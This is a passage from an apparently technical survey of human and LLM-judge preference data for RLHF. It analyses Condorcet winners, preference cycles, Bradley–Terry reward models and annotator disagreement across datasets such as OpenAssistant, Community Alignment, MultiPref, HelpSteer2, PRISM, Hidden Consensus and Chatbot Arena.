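| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | Usually 1 | Ranking | Unreleased | No, if one person ranks |
| OpenAssistant | 2 or more | Several | Ranking | No, merged ranks | Yes, but the merged ranks hide it |
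| HelpSteer2 | 2 | At least 3 | Ratings and graded choice | No | Only through a tie |
| HelpSteer3 | 2 | At least 3 | Graded choice | No | Only through a tie |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | Graded choice | Coded | Only through a tie |
| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 | Ratings | Coded | Only through a tie |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Choice of the best | Coded | Yes, but the choices rarely settle it |
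| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 1 | Choice, ties allowed | Coded | Only through a tie |

With two responses, the one the majority prefers is the Condorcet winner, so there is always a winner unless the vote is tied. Ties are common on small even panels. If 60% of a population prefer one response, four randomly drawn annotators split two against two 35% of the time. Datasets of paired responses, such as HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, are useful for measuring how large majorities are. But a cycle needs at least three responses, so clear majorities on separate pairs, however many, are no evidence that longer lists of responses have a Condorcet winner.

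InstructGPT and PRISM collect judgments on more than two responses at a time, but usually only one person judges each set. One person's ranking always has a top response, and so do one person's ratings unless responses tie for the highest score. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, compares it with HH-RLHF and PRISM. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, and PRISM has 27,172 comparisons. Both have one annotator per prompt, so neither can show whether people disagree about the same responses.

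A Bradley–Terry fit provably finds the recorded Condorcet winner when each pair has one label. Xiao and colleagues say that real alignment tasks frequently meet this condition. HH-RLHF, PRISM, Chatbot Arena and most of InstructGPT meet it, but OpenAssistant, MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets do not. Even where the condition holds, the theorem is often of little use, because the recorded winner in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is just the response that one person preferred to one alternative.

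OpenAI's summary comparisons could contain a cycle if annotators compared every pair among three summaries of the same post. But with only one label per pair, a cycle would be weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because single labels often form cycles that aren't in the annotators' actual preferences.

### OpenAssistant's merged rankings

OpenAssistant is the dataset closest to an election, because several volunteers independently ranked each set of replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied to them as the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. The settings listed in the paper require three rankings per set. People, not a language model, wrote most of the replies.

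The project combined several rankings into one using a variant of the ranked-pairs method, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many annotators prefer each one. It then goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted preferences can't contradict one another, so they yield a ranking, and the release includes each reply's place in it.

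Ranked pairs puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one. No majority prefers another option to the winner, so none of its victories can be part of a cycle, and the method keeps them all. In the colour example, ranked pairs returns blue, red, green. A Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons from this merged ranking scores blue highest, whereas a fit to the five people's separate votes scores red highest. Merging the rankings before training therefore corrects the Borda problem, much as a majority vote on each pair does.

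But the merged ranking has a first place even when there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-annotator cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three majorities are equally strong, so the method's tie-breaking rule decides which it considers first. If it takes A over B and then B over C, it skips C over A and outputs A, B, C. Other orders lead to B, C, A or C, A, B. Each of these rankings is identical to one that three annotators in full agreement could produce.

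Counting cycles would therefore require the individual rankings from before the merge, for prompts with at least three replies. There may not be many such prompts, because the listed settings allow at most two replies to a message, although the project changed its settings during collection. The cycle rate would also have to be compared with chance, since three people who rank three replies at random form a cycle 5.6% of the time. A rate near that could come from annotators who saw no difference between the replies, while a much lower rate would suggest that they shared a view of what makes a reply good.

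The instructions encouraged this shared view. Kilcher and colleagues told annotators to rank replies by how well they followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not by personal belief or length. They also told annotators to penalize missing warnings and bad formatting. Annotators who follow such instructions have fewer reasons to disagree than users who just say which reply they like, so even a reliable count from OpenAssistant would probably understate the conflicts among users.

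### One choice out of four

Community Alignment has the best panels of annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the same responses on 2,582 prompts. Annotators saw four responses and chose the one they liked best, so the order of the other three is unknown.

Of the ten annotators in the table, four choose A, three choose B, two choose C and one chooses D. The table shows two ways to complete their rankings.

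| Annotators | Choice | Rankings with a Condorcet winner | Rankings without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | A > D > B > C | A > B > C > D |
| 3 | B | B > D > A > C | B > C > A > D |
| 2 | C | C > D > A > B | C > A > B > D |
| 1 | D | D > A > B > C | D > C > A > B |

With the rankings in the third column, D beats A six to four, B seven to three and C eight to two, so it is the Condorcet winner even though only one person chose it. With the rankings in the last column, A beats B seven to three, B beats C seven to three, C beats A six to four, and all three beat D. The dataset would record the same ten choices in both cases.

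First choices identify the Condorcet winner only if more than half of the annotators choose the same response, because that response then beats every other. If every response gets less than half, any of the four could be the Condorcet winner, because everyone who chose something else might have ranked it second. First choices also can't prove that there is no Condorcet winner.

A Bradley–Terry fit gives no warning of this. Suppose the developers turn each choice into three comparisons, with the chosen response preferred to each of the others. A then beats B in the data every time someone chooses A and loses every time someone chooses B. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the shares of annotators who choose A and B, the recorded win rate is

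$$\hat P(A\succ B)=\frac{f_A}{f_A+f_B}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r(A)=\log f_A$ and $r(B)=\log f_B$. If every response is chosen at least once and has its own score, the model fits the comparisons for that prompt perfectly, whatever the annotators' full rankings are. The scores rank the responses by how often they were annotators' first choice. For the ten annotators in the table, A comes first, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to D, even though 60% may prefer D to A. The comparisons can't contain a cycle, because one response beats another in the data only if more people chose it first.

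Researchers could still use the 2,582 prompts to set a lower bound on the number of Condorcet winners by counting how often more than half of a panel chose the same response. This bound would hold for the panels but only roughly for the population. With ten random annotators, a response that 60% of the population would choose gets at least six choices 63% of the time, while one that 40% would choose gets at least six 17% of the time. Unreliable annotators add to the uncertainty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

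Zhang and colleagues also ran a much larger survey with the same kind of question. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries, and each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. They chose among a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected by hand. For most prompts, two of the selected answers stood at opposite ends of a scale from cross-national research on values, and the third was balanced. The scale ran either from traditional to secular values or from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

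This design is close to the single-peaked case. If preferences over the three selected answers are single-peaked and neither end is the first choice of half the people, the balanced answer beats both ends, as the medium-length response did in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues report that people's average positions form a single hump around the balanced point in every country, which is consistent with the balanced answer winning on many prompts. But each position averages a person's choices over several prompts, so someone who chose the traditional answer on half of them and the secular answer on the rest would appear balanced. The averages therefore don't identify the winner on any one prompt.

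The survey is also relevant to datasets that sample their responses from language models. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts and found that almost all of the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model did not include one that expressed traditional values, or one that expressed survival values. In one of their examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but if all four responses are secular, the annotators' choices can't show this, and the response that beats the other three may lose to a religious one that the annotators never saw.

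For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values, and added a default response on the first turn. On the survey prompts, this technique raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. Varied responses reveal real disagreements that similar ones hide, so how often a dataset contains a conflict depends on how the developers generate the responses as well as on who judges them. Varied responses should also produce fewer of the meaningless cycles that arise when people choose at random among paraphrases.

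### Direct counts

A short literature search found no study that counts Condorcet winners or cycles in human judgments of three or more responses to the same prompt. The papers on OpenAssistant and Community Alignment do not report such a count in their main results.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, an average of more than four per question. However, they tested for cycles only in language models' judgments, not in the human comparisons.

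Counting cycles in the human comparisons would not have helped much, because nearly all of those comparisons come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. SHP-2 derives preferences from the scores that readers' votes give to comments. It records a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier comment, since the later one had less time to gather votes. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, a cycle would require some comment to score higher than itself. These comparisons therefore can't contain a cycle, even if the readers' actual preferences do.

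The same rule can leave the top response undecided. Suppose three comments appear one after another and end up with scores of 50, 30 and 40. The third counts as preferred to the second, but the rule produces no preference between the first and either of the others, because the first also had the most time to collect votes. Each score also combines the votes of everyone who voted on that comment, and many of those voters may never have compared two comments directly.

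Other developers remove the cycles they find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for cleaning preference data on a large scale, states that cycles typically arise among near-ties, on subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagree. If a cycle in the raw labels contradicts a trusted reward model, the method corrects those labels or gives them less weight. The paper reports that the cleaned labels agree with human judgments better than the raw labels do, so many of the corrected labels may well have been errors. But a reward model can't represent a cycle, so correcting labels to match it removes real cycles along with false ones, and a count of cycles in the cleaned data would be too low.

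### Hidden Consensus

The closest published data with several people and three responses come from Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a prompt usually has one acceptable answer or several. Their introductory example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so people may accept different years depending on which history they have in mind.

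The researchers collected 692,919 comments and other passages from four Malaysian online platforms and had a language model write prompts about the recurring topics, including religion, language, work and privacy. Three different models then wrote one response each. The researchers wanted one response to agree with the position in the prompt, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but the models didn't always comply, particularly on sensitive subjects.

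Three randomly assigned annotators read each prompt and marked every response as acceptable or not, with a short written reason. They could accept all three responses or none. After the researchers removed incoherent prompts and those with missing answers, 107 of the original 371 prompts remained, with 963 ratings from 20 annotators.

On 85 prompts (79.4%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three annotators. Only one response had such a majority on 21 prompts (19.6%), and none did on one prompt (0.9%). Chua and colleagues call the additional majority-approved responses a hidden consensus, because a method that keeps only the most widely accepted response discards them. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three annotators accepted pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career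 obligations.

Chua and colleagues conclude that RLHF compresses several valid answers into one. The numbers alone give only limited support for any particular pattern of agreement, because annotators accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. We can compare the results with an artificial case in which each annotator accepts each response with a probability of 65%, independently of everything else. A response then gets at least two of three acceptances with probability

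$$3(0.65)^2(0.35)+(0.65)^3\approx 0.72$$

and the other figures follow in the same way.

| Share of prompts | Hidden Consensus | Independent acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more responses accepted by a majority | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Exactly one | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| None | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| No single most accepted response | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| Two or more responses accepted by all three | 21.5% | 18.3% |

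With 107 prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance. The comparison shows that the 79.4% follows almost entirely from how readily people accepted responses, and is little evidence of which responses they agreed on. It doesn't show that the annotators answered at random. Their written reasons suggest they didn't, and people who see three good responses may produce the same figures.

Chua and colleagues test for careless acceptance by checking whether annotators who accepted more responses agreed less with the majority, and they find no relation (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation would also be near zero if annotators accepted responses independently of one another, since the other two annotators' decisions wouldn't depend on how many responses the first one accepted.

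### Acceptance and preference

Someone who accepts two responses may like one far more than the other or be indifferent between them, so the most accepted response can lose a majority vote to another. In the Gaza example, the pragmatic response has three acceptances and the balancing one has two. If both annotators who accepted the balancing response preferred it to the pragmatic one, it would win a direct vote by two to one.

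Acceptances can also hide a cycle. If three annotators accept all three responses, their acceptances are the same whether they all rank the responses A > B > C, which makes A a unanimous winner, or their rankings form a cycle, which leaves no winner.

If we assume that annotators prefer every response they accept to every response they reject, we can recover 460 of the 963 pairwise preferences, or 48%. Annotators accepted exactly one response in 90 cases and exactly two in 140, and each of these cases determines the preference for two of the three pairs. They accepted every response in 85 cases and none in six, and these cases determine no preferences.

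Treating the unknown preferences as ties would remove every possible cycle. Let $N(A)$ be the number of annotators who accept A. Those who accept both A and B cancel out, so the margin of A over B is

$$N(A\text{ but not }B)-N(B\text{ but not }A)=N(A)-N(B)$$

When yes-or-no judgments are read as preferences, A beats B exactly when more people accept A, so cycles are impossible in any data of this kind. On this reading, 63 of the 107 prompts have a Condorcet winner, and the other 44 have a tie for first place.

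The response labelled B has the most acceptances overall, with 220 against 212 for A and 193 for C. But when Chua and colleagues keep only the most accepted response for each prompt, A wins on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. They attribute the reversal to keeping a single winner. The tie-breaking rule may be partly responsible, since it decided the winner on 44 of the prompts, and a rule that favours the first response in the list would favour A.

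The study is at most suggestive about contests between responses. People who accept several responses may care little which one they get, so their votes between those responses could be close to even. Small panels would then often choose the wrong winner, and false cycles would be common. But the votes could also be lopsided, because everyone may accept two recipes and still prefer the same one. Chua and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by asking the same annotators to rank the responses they accepted.

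On most of these prompts, a model that missed the Condorcet winner could still have given a response that a majority accepted, so an error in the ranking is less serious than it would be if only one response were acceptable. How far this extends to other prompts is unclear, because the researchers chose subjects on which Malaysians were likely to differ, and they describe the study as a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate for the country.

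### Votes between models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than any of these studies, about 1.7 million across 130 models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. If the votes were spread evenly over the 8,385 possible pairs, each pair would have about 200, enough to confirm a 60% majority for one model over the other but not a 52% majority.

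Such a majority combines votes on thousands of prompts, and it can differ from the majorities on every one of them. In the table, visitors compare models A, B and C on two equally common kinds of prompt.

| Preference | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B over C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A over C | 40% | 70% | 55% |

On the first kind of prompt, model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the second, the cycle is reversed. No prompt of either kind has a Condorcet winner, but in the combined votes A beats B and C, and B beats C, so a leaderboard would rank the models A, B, C.

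Combining votes across prompts can also create a cycle, even when all annotators agree on every prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for stories and a third for translations. Everyone ranks the models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on stories and C > A > B on translations. Each prompt has a unanimous winner, but over all prompts A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. This is Condorcet's paradox with three kinds of prompt in place of three annotators.

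Tests of transitivity or of the Bradley–Terry model on these votes therefore apply to models, not responses. If half of the prompts had a cycle with 60% majorities and the other half had the reverse cycle, every pair of models would tie in the combined votes. The Bradley–Terry model would fit perfectly with equal scores, even though no prompt had a Condorcet winner. A poor fit would also be hard to interpret, because mixing coding, story and translation prompts can produce one even when people agree on every prompt.

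Restricting the votes to a single prompt would not completely solve the problem, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. For example, three models could each have three equally likely responses to a prompt, with all annotators ranking the nine responses in the same order, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| Model | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
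| C | 3, 5, 7 |

If A and B each give one response at random, A's is better in five of the nine possible combinations. The same is true of B against C, and of C against A. The models form a cycle even though everyone ranks the responses in the same order and response 9 beats all the others. Sets of numbers with this property are called nontransitive dice. To find a Condorcet winner among responses, researchers would have to show the same responses to many people, but Chatbot Arena usually generates new ones for each visitor.

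## How annotator disagreement is distributed

Without direct counts of Condorcet winners, the next best evidence is how often people disagree about a single pair of responses, because cycles and mistakes by small panels arise most easily when majorities are narrow.

### Agreement rates

The most useful recent figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which obtained and released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The developers of those datasets had published only labels combined across annotators. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the paper counts a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

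Their measure of agreement is quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Put each answer on a numerical scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Kappa is then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(u-v)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(u-v')^2\big]}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two annotators' answers on the same pair of responses, and $v'$ is an answer on an unrelated pair. Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. If both annotators use the scale in the same way, kappa equals the correlation between their answers. One annotator's answer therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in another's in MultiPref, and about 15% in HelpSteer2.

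Older papers tend to report the percentage of comparisons on which two annotators agree, such as 73% for InstructGPT. For a plain choice between two responses in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of $a$ corresponds to a kappa of $2a-1$, or 0.46 for InstructGPT. By the same formula, MultiPref's kappa would correspond to 63% agreement and HelpSteer2's to 69%. The conversion is rough because MultiPref allowed ties and the weighted measure penalises disagreement between strong preferences more than between slight ones.

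These figures also depend on which annotators developers select and which pairs they keep. InstructGPT, for example, used hand-picked contractors. The original HelpSteer2 release has about 10,000 pairs because it left out those with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them back, which brought the total to about 12,000. Agreement measured on the original release would therefore be higher than the annotators' agreement across all the pairs.

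### Why a single rate is not enough

Suppose two randomly drawn annotators agree 63% of the time. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the probability that they agree is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\tfrac12+2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

so an average over many pairs depends only on the average squared distance from an even split. An agreement rate of 63% arises if every pair splits about 75.5 to 24.5. It also arises if 26% of pairs are unanimous and the other 74% split evenly, since 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63.

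If each annotator has a consistent ranking, the first population can't contain a cycle, because by the triangle inequalities any cycle would include a majority of two-thirds or less. In the second population, most pairs have no majority at all, so a panel's votes could form cycles as meaningless as those among paraphrases.

Three annotators per pair are too few to tell the populations apart. All three agree with probability

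$$p^3+(1-p)^3=1-3p(1-p)$$

which averages 44.5% in both cases. Four annotators are enough, provided there are many pairs. They would split three to one on 47% of pairs in the first population and 37% in the second, and two to two on 21% and 28%. With MultiPref's 10,000 or so pairs, a difference of this size would be easy to see, although four votes say little about any one pair.

Annotators in real datasets are also sometimes indifferent between responses. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on MultiPref, reports that 26% of the judgments are ties after removing very long texts. The rule for counting ties can therefore decide whether a response has a majority.

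### Where the splits fall

Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side had a significant preference.

These percentages can be much higher than the share of pairs with narrow majorities. If 90% of the population preferred the same response on every pair, four random annotators would still disagree on 34% of pairs. The figures for strong disagreement are better evidence of real conflict, because a careless annotator is less likely to report a significant preference for the other response. But even when one of four annotators strongly dissents, a large majority of the population may still agree.

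To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the apparent causes. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Several readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |
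| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about ordinary requests. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. Conflicts over safety and how to refuse appear in MultiPref but not in the HelpSteer2 sample. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so a dataset's mix of prompts partly determines what its annotators disagree about.

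Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive, but they coded only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, even when annotators agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement. Comparing these pairs with unanimous ones would test their conclusion, as would asking the same annotators again.

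Majority preferences are unlikely to form cycles when responses differ only in length, because annotators' preferences about length are probably close to single-peaked. Cycles can arise more easily when responses also differ in format and accuracy, since annotators can weigh the three traits differently.

A developer with one label per pair cannot reliably identify divisive pairs by checking whether a reward model gives the two responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how often the gap between the scores was smaller for a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement than for a pair without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard Bradley–Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, even when trained on every individual judgment. Models that predict a spread of opinion for each response reached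 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, but that is still too unreliable to replace additional annotators.

### Country, politics and other groups

The best evidence on nationality is the YouGov survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. People's average positions on its two scales of values varied widely within each of the five countries, but the distributions were similar across countries.

This is surprising because the scales come from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the difference between countries. That survey asks about topics like the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked people to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as tips on public speaking or ideas for a present, and suggest this is why the countries looked alike. So a developer can't assume that national differences in attitudes will reappear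 in preferences between chatbot responses.

Because the positions are averages, the result doesn't rule out differences between countries on particular prompts. Italians could prefer the more traditional answer on one prompt and Indians on another, and the two countries would still have similar averages. The 60 prompts also avoided politics. The two scales correlate with common political divides, so some of the variation within countries is probably political, but people's positions on the scales don't measure how much.

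Groups can differ sharply on openly political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If people chose between chatbot answers this way, the national vote would be nearly tied, but each of these groups would have a clear majority, so the winner would depend on how many annotators came from each. But the survey measured opinions about policy, and people may judge a chatbot by its balance or politeness as well as its position.

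PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but only one person scored the responses to each prompt, so Americans and Britons may have given different scores just because they asked about different things.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Annotators can also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues measured this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

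Matching PRISM ratings on prompts alone may count ordinary preferences as inconsistencies, because participants scored responses, often several to the same prompt side by side. Someone who gives 90 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question isn't contradicting themselves. This problem is more serious in PRISM than the use of similar rather than identical prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs listed in the main results, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

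The overall rate in PRISM is also unclear. In the main results, 136 of 683 pairs are inconsistent (19.9%), but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 are inconsistent (54.9%). The median of 56.4% is consistent with the rate in the robustness check.

The strongest evidence that annotators can disagree with themselves is a set of 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to "non-attitudes", where people give a score without having an opinion, and 14 to preferences that people construct from whatever seems important at the time. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed,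 so the cases don't show how often people's scores change.

An annotator's scores can change without their preference changing. Someone who scores A at 90 and B at 70 one day, then A at 60 and B at 40 the next, still prefers A. To find out whether preferences reverse, researchers would need to repeat the comparison, not just one of the scores.

The objection about similar prompts applies directly to PluriHarms. The analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven to be equivalent requests in different words, and on these, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to another. But not all the wordings are clearly equivalent. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without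 exploiting them", while its counterpart asks for detailed steps and omits that restriction.

In the other four pairs of prompts, which account for 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In about 106 of these 392, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies includes these cases because it counts every difference of at least 15 points. Annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in only 31 of the 392.

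Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency when they found that filtering changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rated consistently. They then compared the majority verdicts of five-person panels drawn from all annotators with those of panels drawn from the more consistent half. People in that half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only them made the verdicts stricter.

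A high ratio may not mean that someone's ratings are unreliable. Suppose one person rates every prompt about self-harm 95, while another rates a request for safety advice 10 and a request for instructions 95. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, so they can look less consistent even though they may be more careful. Removing such people removes a more lenient or finer-grained standard along with any noise. The 18.6% therefore shows that the majority depends on who is on the panel, but not that the excluded ratings were mistakes. It also concerns the harmfulness of prompts, so we can't infer from it how often filtering would change the preferred response.

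Annotators' age, education, income, religion and political views explained almost none of the variation in the consistency measure, so developers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing different kinds of people. Prompt theme explained more than four times as much of the variance as annotator identity.

### How disagreement leads to cycles

If researchers asked the same people about the same pair twice, they could separate unstable answers from stable differences between people. Let $q_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses the first response, and let $p$ be its average across people. The probability that one person gives the same answer twice, assuming the answers are independent, is

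$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_i^2+(1-q_i)^2\big]=p^2+(1-p)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$

The amount by which people's agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with one another measures how much they differ in a stable way. If both rates are 63%, people have no stable differences. If they agree with themselves 100% of the time, all the disagreement between them is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators for widely used RLHF datasets are rarely asked to judge the same output twice, so this comparison is seldom possible.

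Noise around a shared ranking doesn't create cycles in a large population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats RLHF as a statistical problem, describes a common model in which annotators share one set of scores but follow it with different reliability. Person $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P_i(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(b_i\,[r(y)-r(y')]\big)$$

where a larger $b_i$ means a more reliable annotator. If every $b_i$ is positive, the average of these probabilities rises with the difference in scores and equals one half when the scores are equal. The population therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, though not necessarily the Bradley–Terry model, and has a Condorcet winner unless the top scores are tied.

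The paper points out that the model gives each annotator the same reliability in all contexts. Real annotators may change their criteria from one comparison to the next, which can produce a cycle even if they all agree with one another. Suppose A and B differ mainly in accuracy, B and C in format, and C and A in tone. If everyone judges by the most noticeable difference, they could all choose A over B, B over C and C over A. There would then be no Condorcet winner, even though the agreement rate would be 100%.

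Stable differences between groups can produce strong disagreement without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them C > B > A. The two groups disagree on every pair, so two random people agree on a pair only 52% of the time, close to the minimum of 50%. Yet A beats both alternatives with 60% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. If instead a third of people hold each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two random people agree more often, 56% of the time, but the majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

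Two groups can produce a cycle if their members sometimes depart from their group's ranking, but not if they always follow it, because then the larger group wins every vote. In the next example, 60% of people tend to rank the responses C > B > A, and 40% tend to rank them A > B > C. Each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, in which adjacent responses' scores are one point apart in the larger group and two points apart in the smaller one.

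| Comparison | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 27% | 88% | 51.4% |
| B over C | 27% | 88% | 51.4% |
| C over A | 88% | 2% | 53.6% |

The smaller group narrowly wins the votes between neighbouring responses, because its members follow their own ranking more reliably on those pairs. The larger group wins the vote between the two extremes, where members of both groups nearly always follow their own ranking. Together, these votes form a cycle, although neither group has one on its own. The majorities in this cycle are so narrow that researchers would need thousands of annotators to confirm it.

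Disagreement can also come from different readings of the task. When asked to act as a PostgreSQL database server, one model introduced itself as a server and another imitated the server's command prompt. Both readings are reasonable. Instructions to annotators can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If these readings are equally common and lead to the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the majority preferences form a cycle.

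Interviews with annotators might reveal the cause of the cycle, but repeating the question would not, since everyone would give the same answers again. A clearer instruction would also reveal it. If the developer asked for the most informative response, all three groups could agree on A, and the cycle would disappear. A cycle caused by conflicting values would remain however clearly the developer worded the question.

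## Cycles in preferences labelled by language models

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers have a language model, called a judge, choose between responses instead. As with human labels, the format determines whether a judge's labels can contain a cycle. UltraFeedback consists of ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to four responses per prompt, and Nectar consists of GPT-4's rankings of seven. Neither rankings nor overall ratings can contain a cycle, even if GPT-4's choices would have formed one when it compared the same responses two at a time.

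Cycles can appear when a judge compares every pair of responses separately. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way by having Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 language models' responses to the same prompts. It judged all 91 pairs for each prompt in both orders.

### Measured rates

Several studies have measured how consistent model judges are. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had models compare the answer options of exam questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts with stored responses from many language models. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Max on the same prompts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) had small models decide which of two people should get help first. Chawla and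 colleagues had models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

| Study | Judges | Items compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and 110B | 4 options for each of 1,140 questions | Transitivity score (random choice gets 59.4%) | 89.1% to 96.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 responses to each of 805 prompts | Prompts with a cycle | 0.25% to 2.86% |
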